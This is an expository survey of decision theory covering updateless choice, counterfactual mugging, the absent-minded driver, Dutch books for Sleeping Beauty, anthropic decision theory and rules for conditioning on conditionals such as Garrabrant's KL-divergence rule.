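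Abram Demski uses transparent boxes in *Coherent care* to introduce updateless decision theory. In his analysis, the updateless agent leaves the small box even when the large one is empty. Under the rule above, the agent gains nothing by doing this, because Omega considers only what the agent would do on seeing a full box. Leaving the small box does make sense in a variant Demski mentions in a note, where Omega considers what the agent would do on seeing an empty box. An agent that would leave the small box in that case will find the large one full, and can then take both and win $1,001,000.

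If Omega sometimes makes mistakes in this variant, an agent with the best policy will occasionally see that the large box is empty and still leave the $1,000 behind. Philosophers who defend taking both boxes regard such choices as irrational. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz maintains that taking both transparent boxes is rational because it guarantees the agent $1,000 more. He accepts that almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars, while most people who take both leave with $1,000. Schwarz is criticising the functional decision theory of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that a pattern of behaviour is rational if it is good for the agent, and therefore favour taking one box.

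### The counterfactual calculator

In 2011 Nesov posed a puzzle about using what you observed to choose an answer for a counterfactual world where you observed something else. A test asks whether a number Q is even, and the formula for Q is too complicated to work out by hand. At first you consider even and odd equally likely. You enter the formula into a calculator that is right 99% of the time, and it displays "even". Omega then lets you decide what to write on the test sheet in the counterfactual where the calculator displayed "odd" for the same formula.

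If you condition on your reading, you are 99% sure that Q is even. The formula is the same in both cases, so if Q is even, the calculator that displayed "odd" made an error. You would therefore tell Omega to write "even" on the other sheet as well.

The updateless agent considers four possibilities and gives each its prior probability:

| Q | Display | Prior probability | Each sheet follows its own display | "Even" on both sheets |
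|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | "even" | 49.5% | Right | Right |
| Even | "odd" | 0.5% | Wrong | Right |
| Odd | "odd" | 49.5% | Right | Wrong |
| Odd | "even" | 0.5% | Wrong | Wrong |

If a right answer scores 100 and a wrong one scores 0, writing what each display shows has an expected score of 99. Writing "even" on both sheets is right only if Q is even, so it has an expected score of 50. The updateless agent therefore tells Omega to write "odd" on the other sheet, although it writes "even" on its own.

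Suppose Q is odd. The calculator then displays "odd" in 99% of cases and "even" in 1%. Carrying the answer over does so badly because someone who sees "even" and carries it over makes the answer wrong in all the cases where the display was right. The first assumption fails again, because the answer on the "odd" sheet depends on what the policy prescribes after "even".

The score of 50 also depends on the assumption that Omega makes its offer only where the display reads "even". One of Nesov's readers proposed a different model, in which Omega picks a case at random and copies the answer from there to all the others. In this model, Omega has a 99% chance of picking a case with a correct display, whatever Q is, so carrying the answer over scores 99, the same as following each display.

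In the second model, an agent that conditions on "even" can reach the same tie if it also considers how many cases its answer will affect. If Q is even, which is 99% likely, carrying "even" over corrects the 1% of cases with the wrong display. If Q is odd, which is 1% likely, carrying it over makes the answer wrong in 99% of cases, so the expected gain and loss are equal. Whether you may use your reading to answer for other cases therefore depends on how Omega chooses the case it copies from. Paul Christiano later built a bet around a similar calculator.

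### Probabilities as degrees of concern

In Dai's proposal, the weights on the programs are part of the agent's preferences. The score V(Y) depends only on each weight multiplied by the utility, so two agents with different weights and utilities can behave identically if the products are the same. Suppose two walkers are alike except that the first thinks the odds of rain are twice as high as the second does, while the second cares twice as much about what happens to her when it rains. They will carry umbrellas on the same days.

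This lets us interpret a probability as a degree of concern, or how much the agent cares about what happens in a world. Seeing tails is a reason to give up a 50% belief that the coin landed heads, but it is not obviously a reason to change how much you care about the program in which the coin lands heads. Paying Omega then trades $100 in one program for $10,000 in another that you care about equally.

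Dai suggests that a general decision theory should by default cover what the physicist Max Tegmark calls the Level 4 multiverse, in which every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. An agent's preferences would then extend to all of mathematics. Dai thinks we can't rule this multiverse out, and that we might care about mathematical structures directly, whether or not they exist physically.

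This interpretation makes it harder to say what the weights should be. Evidence can show that a belief is mistaken, but it is less clear what could show that an agent cares about the wrong programs. Dai acknowledges that nobody knows how to turn vague human preferences into exact preferences over mathematical structures.

Dai's general version defines utility over the combined histories of all the programs, so an agent's preferences may also not reduce to fixed weights and separate utilities for each program. For example, an agent might want at least one program to turn out well and not care how many others do. Some contributors go further and question whether an updateless agent needs to maximise expected utility in each world. The usual arguments for doing so require an agent's separate decisions to be consistent with each other, but an agent that chooses one policy for everything makes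 only one decision.

### Whether to pay

Nesov concedes that paying looks absurd after the coin has landed tails, since you lose $100 and nothing good comes of it. In a postscript, he rules out two easy justifications. You will never meet Omega again, so you can't be paying to get future offers. The coin also lands tails in almost all branches of the quantum multiverse, so you can't be paying to benefit versions of yourself who saw heads. The only gain left is in a possible outcome that didn't happen, and someone who refuses to pay can reasonably ask why that should justify a real loss.

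A reader of Nesov's post replied by imagining that Omega instead tells you the coin landed heads, and that you would have received $10,000 if you were someone who would have paid on tails. You would then wish you were such a person, which requires paying when the coin lands tails. Another reader objected that this describes someone who has yet to learn the result, because once you know the coin landed tails, you no longer have a chance at the $10,000.

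A third reader compared the mugging to a lottery with a $10,000 prize, in which only two tickets are left and one of them must win. You are out when the seller calls, so your friend Bob buys a ticket for you with $100 of his own money. It loses. Several people agreed that you should pay Bob back, even though you now know the ticket was worthless. But one of them pointed out that you have a long-term relationship with Bob and not with Omega. LessWrong's entry on the mugging also reports that people's answers depend on how the case is presented. According to Yudkowsky, most people would pay if Omega were a familiar part of the world that regularly made such offers.

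In a symmetric version of the mugging, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid on the other result. Someone who always pays gains $9,900 on either result, while someone who always refuses gets nothing. Unlike in the original mugging, the policy of paying is therefore better in the world that actually happens. A follower of CDT still refuses, because paying on heads can't affect what she would have done on tails. EDT can recommend paying even after conditioning, if the agent considers its choice on heads good evidence of what it would have chosen on tails. This reasoning doesn't help EDT in the original mugging, where an agent that has seen tails has nothing to win.

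Demski defends updateless choice in *Coherent care* by changing what counts as a decision problem. He thinks of a decision theory as a design for an agent. A decision problem takes such a design, runs it in a situation, and produces a result. He compares designs by their average results, provided that each has accurate beliefs about the situation. He calls such beliefs calibrated and offers two definitions of calibration.

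The first condition requires that an agent that observes o have the probabilities that are correct given o. Omega may still examine what the agent would do after an observation that never occurs. Counterfactual mugging and the transparent boxes problem both meet this condition. Agents that pay in counterfactual mugging do better on average, as do agents that leave the small box in the transparent boxes problem, so Demski concludes that updateless decision theory is optimal for problems of this type.

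On the second definition, the agent's beliefs must be accurate every time something consults its decision procedure, including when Omega does so to make a prediction. Suppose Omega predicts your choice by simulating you, and the simulated person also sees tails. Seeing tails then doesn't rule out heads, because you could be either the real person in a world where the coin landed tails or the simulated one in a world where it landed heads. One person sees tails in each world, so the self-indication update and the minimal update both leave heads at 50%. If you care about the real person's money, paying is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = $4,950 even after you condition, so the updateful agent pays.

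Demski prefers the first definition because it seems to cover more problems, though he says he could be persuaded that the two are equally general. Someone who rejects average performance as the standard can still refuse to pay, and Demski has a separate argument for such people. He thinks of an agent as a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, so good advice should not set some of its decisions against others. An agent that would sign a contract before the toss to make itself pay, but would refuse afterwards without the contract, is in conflict with itself.

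He also acknowledges a drawback of updateless decision theory. CDT and EDT need only the agent's present beliefs (and, for CDT, information about causes), while an updateless agent also needs a prior. The choice of prior can determine whether the agent pays Omega. One reader of Nesov's post imagined a rival called No-mega, who gives you $10,000 if you would have refused Omega. Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950(1 − p) dollars, and refusing is worth 10,000p dollars, so refusing is better if p is above about 33%.

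An updateful agent can dismiss No-mega when Omega appears. An updateless agent that began with p at 40% has to keep using that figure, so it refuses to pay even when facing Omega. Nesov's calculation of $4,950 therefore assumes a prior in which Omega's offer is already certain and only the coin is in doubt. Anyone applying updateless decision theory has to decide which facts to build into the prior, and Demski considers this one of the theory's main philosophical problems.

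Demski argues for updateless choice but leaves room for refusing to pay. He suggests that an agent may be uncertain about what it should care about, and might represent this uncertainty by dividing the possible worlds into groups. A policy is acceptable if no other policy is better for one group without being worse for another. If heads and tails belong to the same group, the agent compares average payoffs and pays. If they belong to different groups, paying gains $10,000 on heads but loses $100 on tails, so neither policy beats the other and the agent may refuse. In the symmetric mugging, this test still rules out always refusing, because always paying is better for both groups. The proposal, which Demski describes as unfinished, would let someone turn Omega down because she cares only about how the coin really landed.

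## Bets by agents with copies: Dutch books and optimality results, 1997 to 2024

The theorems on conditioning assume that the agent makes one decision per world. An agent that forgets its earlier decisions, or has copies, may apply the same policy several times in one world. Planning and conditioning can then lead to different choices even if nobody predicts the agent's behaviour. Whether they do depends on both the agent's rule for self-locating beliefs and whether it uses EDT or CDT.

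### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, imagine a man in a bar planning his drive home. The second highway exit leads home and is worth 4 to him. The first leads to a disastrous area and is worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, which is worth 1. He can't tell the exits apart, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

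If he has to choose one action for every exit, his best plan is to keep driving, which is worth 1. A plan to leave would take him off at the first exit, which is worth 0. When he reaches an exit while following his best plan, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, since he will pass both. Leaving now seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, so he wants to abandon the plan, even though he already knew in the bar that he would reach an exit and his preferences haven't changed. His reasoning can also go in a circle, because if he decides that he leaves at any exit, he must be at the first one, where he should drive on.

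He can do better by randomising. Let p be the probability that he drives on at each exit, with a fresh random choice each time. He takes the second exit with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so

EU(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The best p is 2/3, which gives an expected value of 4/3. In the earlier derivation, each decision had its own term, which the agent could maximise separately. Here the agent cannot do that, because the same p applies at both exits.

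What should he believe when he reaches an exit? Piccione and Rubinstein weight each exit by how often he would be there if he made the trip many times. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second on two-thirds of trips, so the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. This is the self-indication update, applied to moments in one person's life instead of to different people. If he follows CDT, he treats his behaviour at the other exit as fixed, with a 2/3 chance of driving on. His options are then worth:

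- leaving now: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6
- driving on now: 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. Both values are higher than 4/3 because his weights double-count every trip that reaches the second exit.

The tie arises because the slope of EU(p) is zero at the best policy. Suppose he raises p slightly. At the first exit, driving on instead of leaving gains him 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. At the second exit it loses him 3, but he reaches that exit only with probability p. The combined effect is 4 − 3p − 3p = 4 − 6p, which is the slope of EU(p). The CDT driver compares his options using the same sum, divided by 5/3, the expected number of exits he reaches. Piccione and Rubinstein use this argument to prove that in any finite problem of this kind, the best policy passes the driver's test.

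Other ways of reasoning at the exit lead the driver to a worse result. Suppose he divides the probability of each trip equally between the exits on it, as the self-sampling update does. He then assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first exit and 1/3 to being at the second. Driving on has an expected value of 5/3 and leaving has 4/3, so a CDT driver always drives on and gets 1.

He could instead keep the weights based on visits but assume that whatever p he chooses now will also apply at any later exit. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, he would then want to lower p from 2/3 to 1/3. The only p he would not want to change is 4/9, which has an ex ante value of about 1.19. Piccione and Rubinstein see some appeal in both this assumption and treating the other choice as fixed, but think neither is always valid. They have no firm view on how to resolve the paradox, but think committing to the best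 ex ante policy is obviously the right rule of behaviour.

### Two Dutch books for Sleeping Beauty

Philosophers usually discuss these questions using the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga published in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she doesn't remember Monday's awakening, so she can never tell what day it is when she wakes. Halfers say her probability of heads should then be 1/2, as it was on Sunday, and thirders say it should be 1/3. Her awakenings correspond to the observers in the earlier coin example, so the self-indication update gives 1/3 and the other two updates give 1/2.

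One way to test these answers is to look for a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one at a time but that guarantees a loss overall. Briggs (2010) constructed one in which e is a small bonus that makes otherwise neutral bets attractive:

| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | +15 + 2e | −15 + e |
| Each awakening | −20 + e | +5 + e |
| Total from accepting every time | −5 + 3e | −5 + 3e |

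The Sunday bet has an expected value of 1.5e, so Beauty accepts it whatever she will believe on waking. Her response to the second bet depends on both her update rule and her decision theory.

Under EDT, if she accepts now, she expects to accept on both days if the coin lands tails, winning 10 + 2e in total. If she also uses the self-indication update, the bet is worth 1/3 × (−20 + e) + 2/3 × (10 + 2e) = 5e/3. She accepts, and loses 5 − 3e however the coin lands. If she uses EDT but keeps her probability of heads at 1/2, the bet is worth −5 + 1.5e and she refuses. She also refuses if she combines CDT with the self-indication update. On tails she then counts only the 5 + e from the present bet, so the bet is worth −10/3 + e.

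An updateless Beauty compares policies by their expected value under Sunday's probabilities. Accepting the second bet whenever it is offered has an expected value of −5 + 1.5e, so she refuses it too.

An earlier Dutch book by Christopher Hitchcock (2004) works against halfers who follow CDT. Conitzer (2015) sets out the bets in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*. The Sunday bet loses 15 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the bet at each awakening wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. A halfer who follows CDT is indifferent to each bet, so a small bonus makes her accept them. On heads she loses 15 and wins 10, and on tails she wins 15 and loses 10 twice, so she loses 5 overall either way. A halfer who follows EDT expects the awakening bets to lose 20 in total on tails, so she refuses them.

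Let N be the number of times Beauty wakes in a world, and let X be what one bet pays there. The table shows how each combination weights X and what the awakening bets are worth to her without the bonus.

| Beauty's rules | Weight on X | Hitchcock's bet | Briggs's bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, heads stays at 1/2 | P(w) | 0 | −7.5 |
| CDT, self-indication | P(w) · N | −3.3 | −3.3 |
| EDT, heads stays at 1/2 | P(w) · N | −5 | −5 |
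| EDT, self-indication | P(w) · N² | −10 | 0 |

Beauty wins or loses X each time she wakes, so the ex ante value of always accepting a bet is the sum of P(w) · N · X over worlds w, where N is the number of times she wakes in w. Two of the combinations use these weights, apart from a rescaling that doesn't affect her choice. A thirder who follows CDT gets the factor N from the self-indication update, and a halfer who follows EDT gets it from the number of bets she expects to make. A halfer who follows CDT leaves N out, and a thirder who follows EDT includes it twice. Briggs proved that the first two combinations are immune to Dutch books. Conitzer notes that the proof assumes Beauty always has the same information when she wakes.

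A Dutch book can't settle what Beauty should believe unless we already know which decision theory she should use. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), which defends halfing, responds to Hitchcock's bets by arguing that CDT is the wrong theory for this problem. Briggs's bets are also open to the reply, made in DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, that a Beauty who could commit herself on Sunday would avoid the loss.

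A fair Dutch book must not rely on information that Beauty lacks. Hitchcock illustrates this with a failed Dutch book against thirders. On Sunday, Beauty pays 15 for a ticket worth 30 on heads. On Monday, she pays 20 for a ticket worth 30 on tails, so she loses 5 however the coin lands. But if she knows that the bookmaker comes only on Mondays, she learns from his arrival that it is Monday. Her probability of tails then returns to 1/2, and she refuses the second ticket. If he also comes on Tuesdays, she buys the second ticket twice on tails and gains 5 overall. The two successful Dutch books avoid this problem because the bookmaker can sleep, wake and forget on the same schedule as Beauty.

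Halfers disagree about what Beauty should believe if someone tells her that it is Monday. Under the minimal update, her credence in heads stays at 1/2. Under the self-sampling update, it rises to 2/3, because her awakening was certain to be on Monday if the coin landed heads but had only a 1/2 chance of being on Monday if it landed tails. Kai Draper and Joel Pust (2008) found a Dutch book against halfers who move to 2/3. For example, such a halfer could accept Hitchcock's Sunday bet and then, on learning that it is Monday, a bet that wins 10 on heads and loses 20 on tails. She loses 5 either way, apart from any bonus. Following EDT doesn't prevent the loss, because she makes the second bet only once in each world.

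### When the best policy survives updating

Avoiding a certain loss is a weak requirement, since an agent can meet it by refusing every bet. A stronger test is whether the best ex ante policy remains acceptable to an updateful agent each time it acts. The same two combinations pass this test, under different conditions. Tewolde and colleagues study both combinations as alternatives to ex ante optimality.

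The first is CDT with the self-indication update. In Cooper and colleagues' statement of Piccione and Rubinstein's result, every ex ante optimal policy is acceptable to such an agent if its choice is linked to the rest of the world only through exact copies. A policy is "acceptable" if, when the copies follow it, no action is better for the agent than the ones it prescribes. The agent must also be able to randomise, with an independent draw for each decision, or the result can fail. The best plan for the driver who can't randomise is to always drive on, but under CDT he prefers to leave, because he values leaving at 2 and driving on at 1.

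The result does not rule out bad policies. Suppose Beauty wakes on both days and wins $10 if she presses a button both times. CDT permits never pressing it, because if she doesn't press it on one day, pressing it on the other wins her nothing. Under EDT, she presses it, because she expects that if she presses it now, she will press it both times.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) proved that the second combination, EDT with the minimal update, is ex ante optimal. On DiGiovanni's reading, the proof requires that other agents act as I do if and only if they are in exactly my epistemic situation, and that I care about their payoffs as much as my own.

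The reason is similar to the one for an agent without copies. The worlds that the minimal update rules out don't affect the comparison between actions if nothing in them depends on what the agent would do on observing o. In the remaining worlds, the prior probabilities keep their proportions, and EDT counts the choices of everyone who observes o. The agent therefore ranks its actions as it would rank, ex ante, the policies that differ only in what they prescribe for o. For the driver, every trip includes an exit, so reaching one rules nothing out. He values each p at 4p − 3p² and chooses 2/3. This combination still fails in counterfactual mugging, because the payoff in the excluded world depends on the agent's choice.

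### Replacing a predictor with simulations

CDT has more trouble when the agent's choice is linked to something other than an exact copy of the agent. Cooper and colleagues ask whether an agent facing a predictor could still reach the best policy through CDT if it thought it might be part of the prediction.

In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 75% of the time, they model the predictor as tossing a coin. On tails, it simulates the agent and puts the million in the closed box if the simulated agent takes that box alone. On heads, it fills the box or leaves it empty at random. An agent that can't tell whether it is real or simulated is in the same position as Sleeping Beauty, because there is one instance of it on heads and two on tails.

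With the self-indication update, a CDT agent assigns a 1/3 chance to being the simulation. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in that box. If it is real, leaving the other box costs it $1,000. If the agent cares about the real agent's winnings, it therefore values taking one box at about $332,667 more than taking both.

A halfer assigns only a 1/4 chance to being the simulation, but still takes one box if the prize is $1,000,000. The two update rules can disagree when the prize is smaller. If the closed box contains either nothing or an amount M, taking it alone is the better policy ex ante when M is above $2,000. A CDT agent using the self-indication update has the same threshold, while the halfer's is $3,000. At a prize of $2,500, the halfer takes both boxes, a policy worth $1,625, although taking one is worth $1,875.

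Cooper and colleagues apply the idea to a harder case, a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins called Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora faces the choice twice, forgets the first occasion, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora would cooperate at this rate if, each time, she ran three simulations of Dorothea and followed the majority with probability 5/6. There would then be six simulations and one real Dorothea, so the self-indication update gives Dorothea a 1/7 chance of being real.

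How far this method extends depends on the mathematical form of the link, F:

- If F is a polynomial of a suitable kind, simulations can reproduce it exactly, and every ex ante optimal policy is acceptable under CDT with the self-indication update.
- If F is continuous, a series of simulation models can approximate it, and the best policies in these models approach best policies for the original problem.
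- If F is differentiable, Cooper and colleagues give two further ways to assign self-locating beliefs. Under both of them, every ex ante optimal policy is acceptable to a CDT agent. One, which they call generalised generalised thirding, does not require the agent to imagine any simulations.

These repairs have limits. If F is discontinuous, then in some cases no reasonable rule for self-locating beliefs always makes the best policy acceptable under CDT. F is discontinuous if, for example, a predictor fills the box only when the agent's probability of taking it alone reaches some threshold. Cooper and colleagues show that they also have to assume that actions depending on the agent's policy are independent draws once the policy is fixed. Their version of CDT also works badly in much simpler problems if the agent cannot randomise.

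### A Dutch book against EDT with the minimal update

The result for EDT fails if someone with different information is likely to make the same choice. Conitzer gives an example with coloured rooms. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, again without remembering the first awakening. One coin toss determines whether Monday's room is white or black, and a second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

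On Sunday, Beauty can pay 20 for a ticket worth 42 if the second coin says "grey". Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a ticket worth 33 if it says "opposite". The four equally likely results are:

| Monday | Tuesday | Sunday bet | Bets on waking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| White | Black | −20 | +9 + 9 | −2 |
| Black | White | −20 | +9 + 9 | −2 |
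| Black | Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |

The Sunday ticket has an expected gain of 1, so she buys it. Suppose she then wakes in a white room. This rules out the last row. Each remaining row has exactly one white awakening and one of another colour, so the self-indication, self-sampling and minimal updates all give each of these rows probability 1/3. "Opposite" therefore has probability 2/3.

Under CDT, the second ticket is worth 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2, and she refuses it. Under EDT, she also considers what she would do in a black room. Her situation there mirrors her present one, so if she buys now, she expects to buy there too. She would then gain 18 on "opposite", so the ticket is worth 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4. She buys it, reasons the same way if she wakes in the black room, and loses 2 for certain.

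She mistakenly counts purchases in black rooms without considering all the worlds that have a black room. Buying in a black room loses money only in the last row, which she rules out because her present room is white. An updateless agent includes that row, so she calculates that buying in both white and black rooms has an ex ante value of 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3, and refuses.

Conitzer diagnoses two errors: EDT counts an action once for every situation sufficiently like the present one, and halfing fails to give a world extra weight for every situation in it that is indistinguishable from the present one. In the original Sleeping Beauty problem these are the same situations, so the errors cancel. In the coloured rooms, Beauty can distinguish white from black but still expects to choose alike in both, so the errors no longer cancel.

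Beauty could avoid the Dutch book by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence of what she would do in a black one. Conitzer finds this implausible, because if we see Kim treat someone on her left kindly, we also expect her to be kind to people on her right, unless we know of a relevant difference between the sides. We could also stipulate that a brain scan has shown Beauty that the colour of the room has no effect on her decisions. The link need not be perfect, since the ticket has a positive value under EDT if buying it now raises the probability that she buys in the other room by more than 1/3.

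The Dutch book also works without memory loss. In another version, two psychological twins share a bank account. One wakes whenever Beauty would have woken in a white room, and the other whenever she would have woken in a black room. If both follow EDT, they lose 2 from the account in the same way. Conitzer concedes that a sure loss for two people is less clearly a sign of irrationality than a sure loss for one. But the usual excuse, that rational people with different aims can harm each other, doesn't apply to twins who both want to maximise the same account.

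Conitzer considers this a serious problem for EDT. A defender could restrict the theory to cases where a choice is evidence about the environment and not about similar choices, though Conitzer is not sure this can be done coherently. DiGiovanni instead concludes that if the minimal update can also lead an EDT agent into a sure loss, Dutch books are a poor reason to prefer it to other update rules.

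### Betting without self-locating probabilities

The other condition on the result for EDT is how much the agent cares about its copies. Armstrong (2011) makes this central to *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. He thinks we can work out what Beauty should do from the odds of the coin and her preferences, without deciding how likely she is to be in any particular awakening.

In his example, Beauty can buy a coupon each time she wakes. It pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she pays x and cares about the total welfare of her copies, she counts the result twice on tails. A policy of buying has an ex ante value of

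1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 1.5x,

so she should buy at any price below £2/3. If she instead cares about their average welfare, two gains of 1 − x count as one. The policy is worth 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1/2 − x, and she should buy only below £1/2. The first Beauty bets as if she were a thirder and the second as if she were a halfer, but neither has assigned a probability to heads on waking. Someone who cares only about a cause, and would put all the winnings towards it, has the same £2/3 limit as the first.

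The average also depends on whom it includes. If Beauty averages over her copies and one other person, her limit rises to £4/7. With ten others it is about £0.65, and it approaches £2/3 as the number grows. Armstrong sees a close parallel with the self-sampling update, which depends on a reference class. He identifies that class with the people one cares about.

Selfishness is ambiguous. Suppose no one exists before the toss. Tails creates two otherwise identical people, Beauty and Snow White, while heads creates just one of them, chosen with equal probability. If Beauty cares only about her own body, a heads world containing only Snow White doesn't matter to her. Buying is then worth 1/4 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x), so she will pay at most £2/3. If she identifies with whoever has her psychology, she counts the loss in both heads worlds and will pay at most £1/2.

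Armstrong objects that the Dutch book arguments assume a particular view of how much the copies value one another. A Beauty who averages over awakenings would accept Hitchcock's second bet. On tails, she averages her two losses of 10 to a loss of 10. If she counts Sunday's gain of 15 in full, she considers herself 5 ahead, so the bets don't guarantee a loss by her own standard.

To reach these results, Armstrong assumes that an agent can commit its future self to a decision if that self remembers the commitment and shares its preferences. This is enough for an unselfish Beauty, who can choose a policy on Sunday. When there is no Sunday, he adds the principle that the right decision doesn't depend on how the problem arose. For selfish agents he needs a third principle, that two problems should have the same answer if they offer the same combinations of linked choices with the same utilities.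 He acknowledges that a follower of CDT could reject this third principle because it assumes that the copies' choices are linked.

His anthropic decision theory extends the approach to agents who are not identical. A "linking" is a restriction on the combinations of choices that two agents might make, and it is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both believe it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, "we will choose alike" is self-confirming because two players who believe it will both cooperate, but "we will choose differently" is not, because two players who believe it will both defect and so choose alike. An agent following the theory adopts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, then maximises expected utility given that linking and the ordinary probabilities of the worlds.

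For instance, each Beauty might have an independent 50% chance of valuing the coupon at 5p above its face value because she likes its colour. They can still rely on choosing alike if the price is below £2/3 or more than 5p above it. Between those prices, assuming that they will choose alike would be self-defeating, because a Beauty who likes the colour might buy while one who doesn't would refuse. If the agents differ more widely, they may disagree about how to divide the gains from cooperating, and Armstrong doesn't say how they should settle this.

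## How to condition on an action without conditioning on the observation, 2017 to 2023

EDT values an option by conditioning on it, so an updateless agent that uses EDT has to condition on its policy. Its prior therefore has to contain something that counts as following that policy. The formula for the ex ante values in the betting problems leaves out this conditioning step.

Updateful EDT avoids this difficulty by conditioning on both the observation and the action. After observing o, it values an action a at the expected utility E(u | o and a). An updateless agent can't use this value because it is conditional on o, but the agent can't simply leave out o either. If the walker conditions on "I carry my umbrella", she doesn't learn how she responds to the barometer, because she might carry it after either reading. She needs to evaluate "I carry my umbrella if the barometer is falling" without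 assuming that it is falling.

### The cost of choosing a whole policy

UDT1.1 avoids the question by comparing complete policies, and the problem specifies the results of each. The drawback is that the number of policies grows very quickly. The textbook section *Sequential Decisions* considers a yes-or-no decision that depends on n yes-or-no signals. The signals have 2^n possible combinations and a policy needs an answer for each, so there are 2^(2^n) policies. Three signals give 256 policies, and five give about 4.3 billion. An agent that waits for the signals before choosing an action compares only two options.

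The numbers grow in the same way if the agent acts repeatedly. With |O| possible observations and |A| possible actions at each of n steps, *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* counts roughly |A|^(|O|^n) policies. A predictor might respond to any feature of the policy, so the prior must give the probability of each next observation under every policy, which makes the prior at least as large as the set of policies. The post criticizes the reliance of such an agent on a huge amount of data about its environment, which the problem description supplies at the start without explaining where it came from. The post also identifies no general way to shorten the search, since for any policy there could be an environment that rewards that policy and punishes all the others.

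An agent that chose one action at a time would avoid most of this problem, but it would need a way to condition on "a if o".

### Reading the plan as "not o, or a"

In elementary logic, the material conditional "if o, then a" means "not o, or a", so it is false only if o happens and a does not. It is an ordinary event in the agent's prior, so the agent can condition on it.

*Conditioning on Conditionals* (Garrabrant, 2017) illustrates the problem with a small example. There are two possible observations, o and o′, and two actions, a and a′, and the prior gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4. Conditioning on "not o, or a" rules out the combination of o with a′ and leaves the other three with 1/3 each, so the probability of o falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The agent has gained evidence that it won't see o merely by considering an action, without observing anything.

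Conditioning on "not o, or a" multiplies the odds of o by P(a | o), which is below 1 unless the agent was already certain that it would do a on seeing o. The less the agent expected to take the action, the more the odds fall, and this can distort its choice. Suppose someone is 90% sure that she would leave the building if the fire alarm rang. Conditioning on a plan to leave multiplies the odds of an alarm by 0.9, while conditioning on a plan to stay multiplies them by 0.1, so staying looks attractive because it seems to prevent alarms.

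Philosophers disagree about whether it is a mistake to lower the probability of a conditional's antecedent after learning the conditional from another person. In an example from *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* (Douven and Romeijn, 2009), Sarah and Marian plan to have drinks at a hotel. Marian finds out that a wedding party will occupy the inside area if it rains, so she tells Sarah that they can't have drinks at the hotel if it rains. Sarah should rule out drinks there if it rains, but it would be odd for her to conclude that rain is less likely.

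Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019) defend the material conditional in *Learning From Conditionals*. If Sarah learns for certain that there won't be both rain and drinks, she has ruled out one way it could rain, so on that alone rain should become less probable. They think the example seems odd because Sarah also learns that something she considers independent of the weather will keep them from drinking inside if it rains. If she conditions on both, her probability of rain doesn't change.

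This defence doesn't directly help an agent that is comparing actions, because the agent hasn't been told which action it will take. But the defence suggests adding to the prior a fact that is independent of the observation as a remedy.

### Garrabrant's rule

Garrabrant treats "a, given o" as a constraint on the agent's probabilities instead of an event. The agent looks for a new distribution Q that makes a certain given o and otherwise stays as close as possible to the prior P. He measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

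D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where x runs over the combinations of observation, action and utility. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. It isn't symmetric, so minimising D(P‖Q) and minimising D(Q‖P) can give different results.

Minimising D(Q‖P) gives the same answer as the material conditional. Garrabrant minimises D(P‖Q) instead. This divergence is infinite if Q rules out something that P allows, so he first requires a to have probability x given o, with x below 1, and then lets x approach 1. In the example with two observations, the two methods give:

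| Combination | Prior | "Not o, or a" | Garrabrant's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o, a | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| o, a′ | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| o′, a | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| o′, a′ | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Garrabrant's rule moves the probability of a′ to a within the cases where the agent sees o, and leaves the probability of o at 1/2. He prefers this rule because the agent's choice of action should not change the probability of its observation. He also thinks D(Q‖P) has its arguments in the wrong order, since the distribution being chosen usually comes second.

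Douven and Romeijn had already reached a rule of this type through a puzzle that Bas van Fraassen published in 1981. Judy Benjamin, a soldier, is lost and thinks she is equally likely to be in any of four quadrants. Red and Blue territory each contain two quadrants, one of which is a headquarters area. She learns by radio that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the headquarters area. Minimising D(Q‖P) lowers her probability of being in Red territory from 50% to about 47%, although the message seems irrelevant to which territory she is in. Minimising D(P‖Q) leaves it at 50%. Eva and colleagues also favour D(P‖Q) for conditionals that, like this one, leave some doubt about the consequent.

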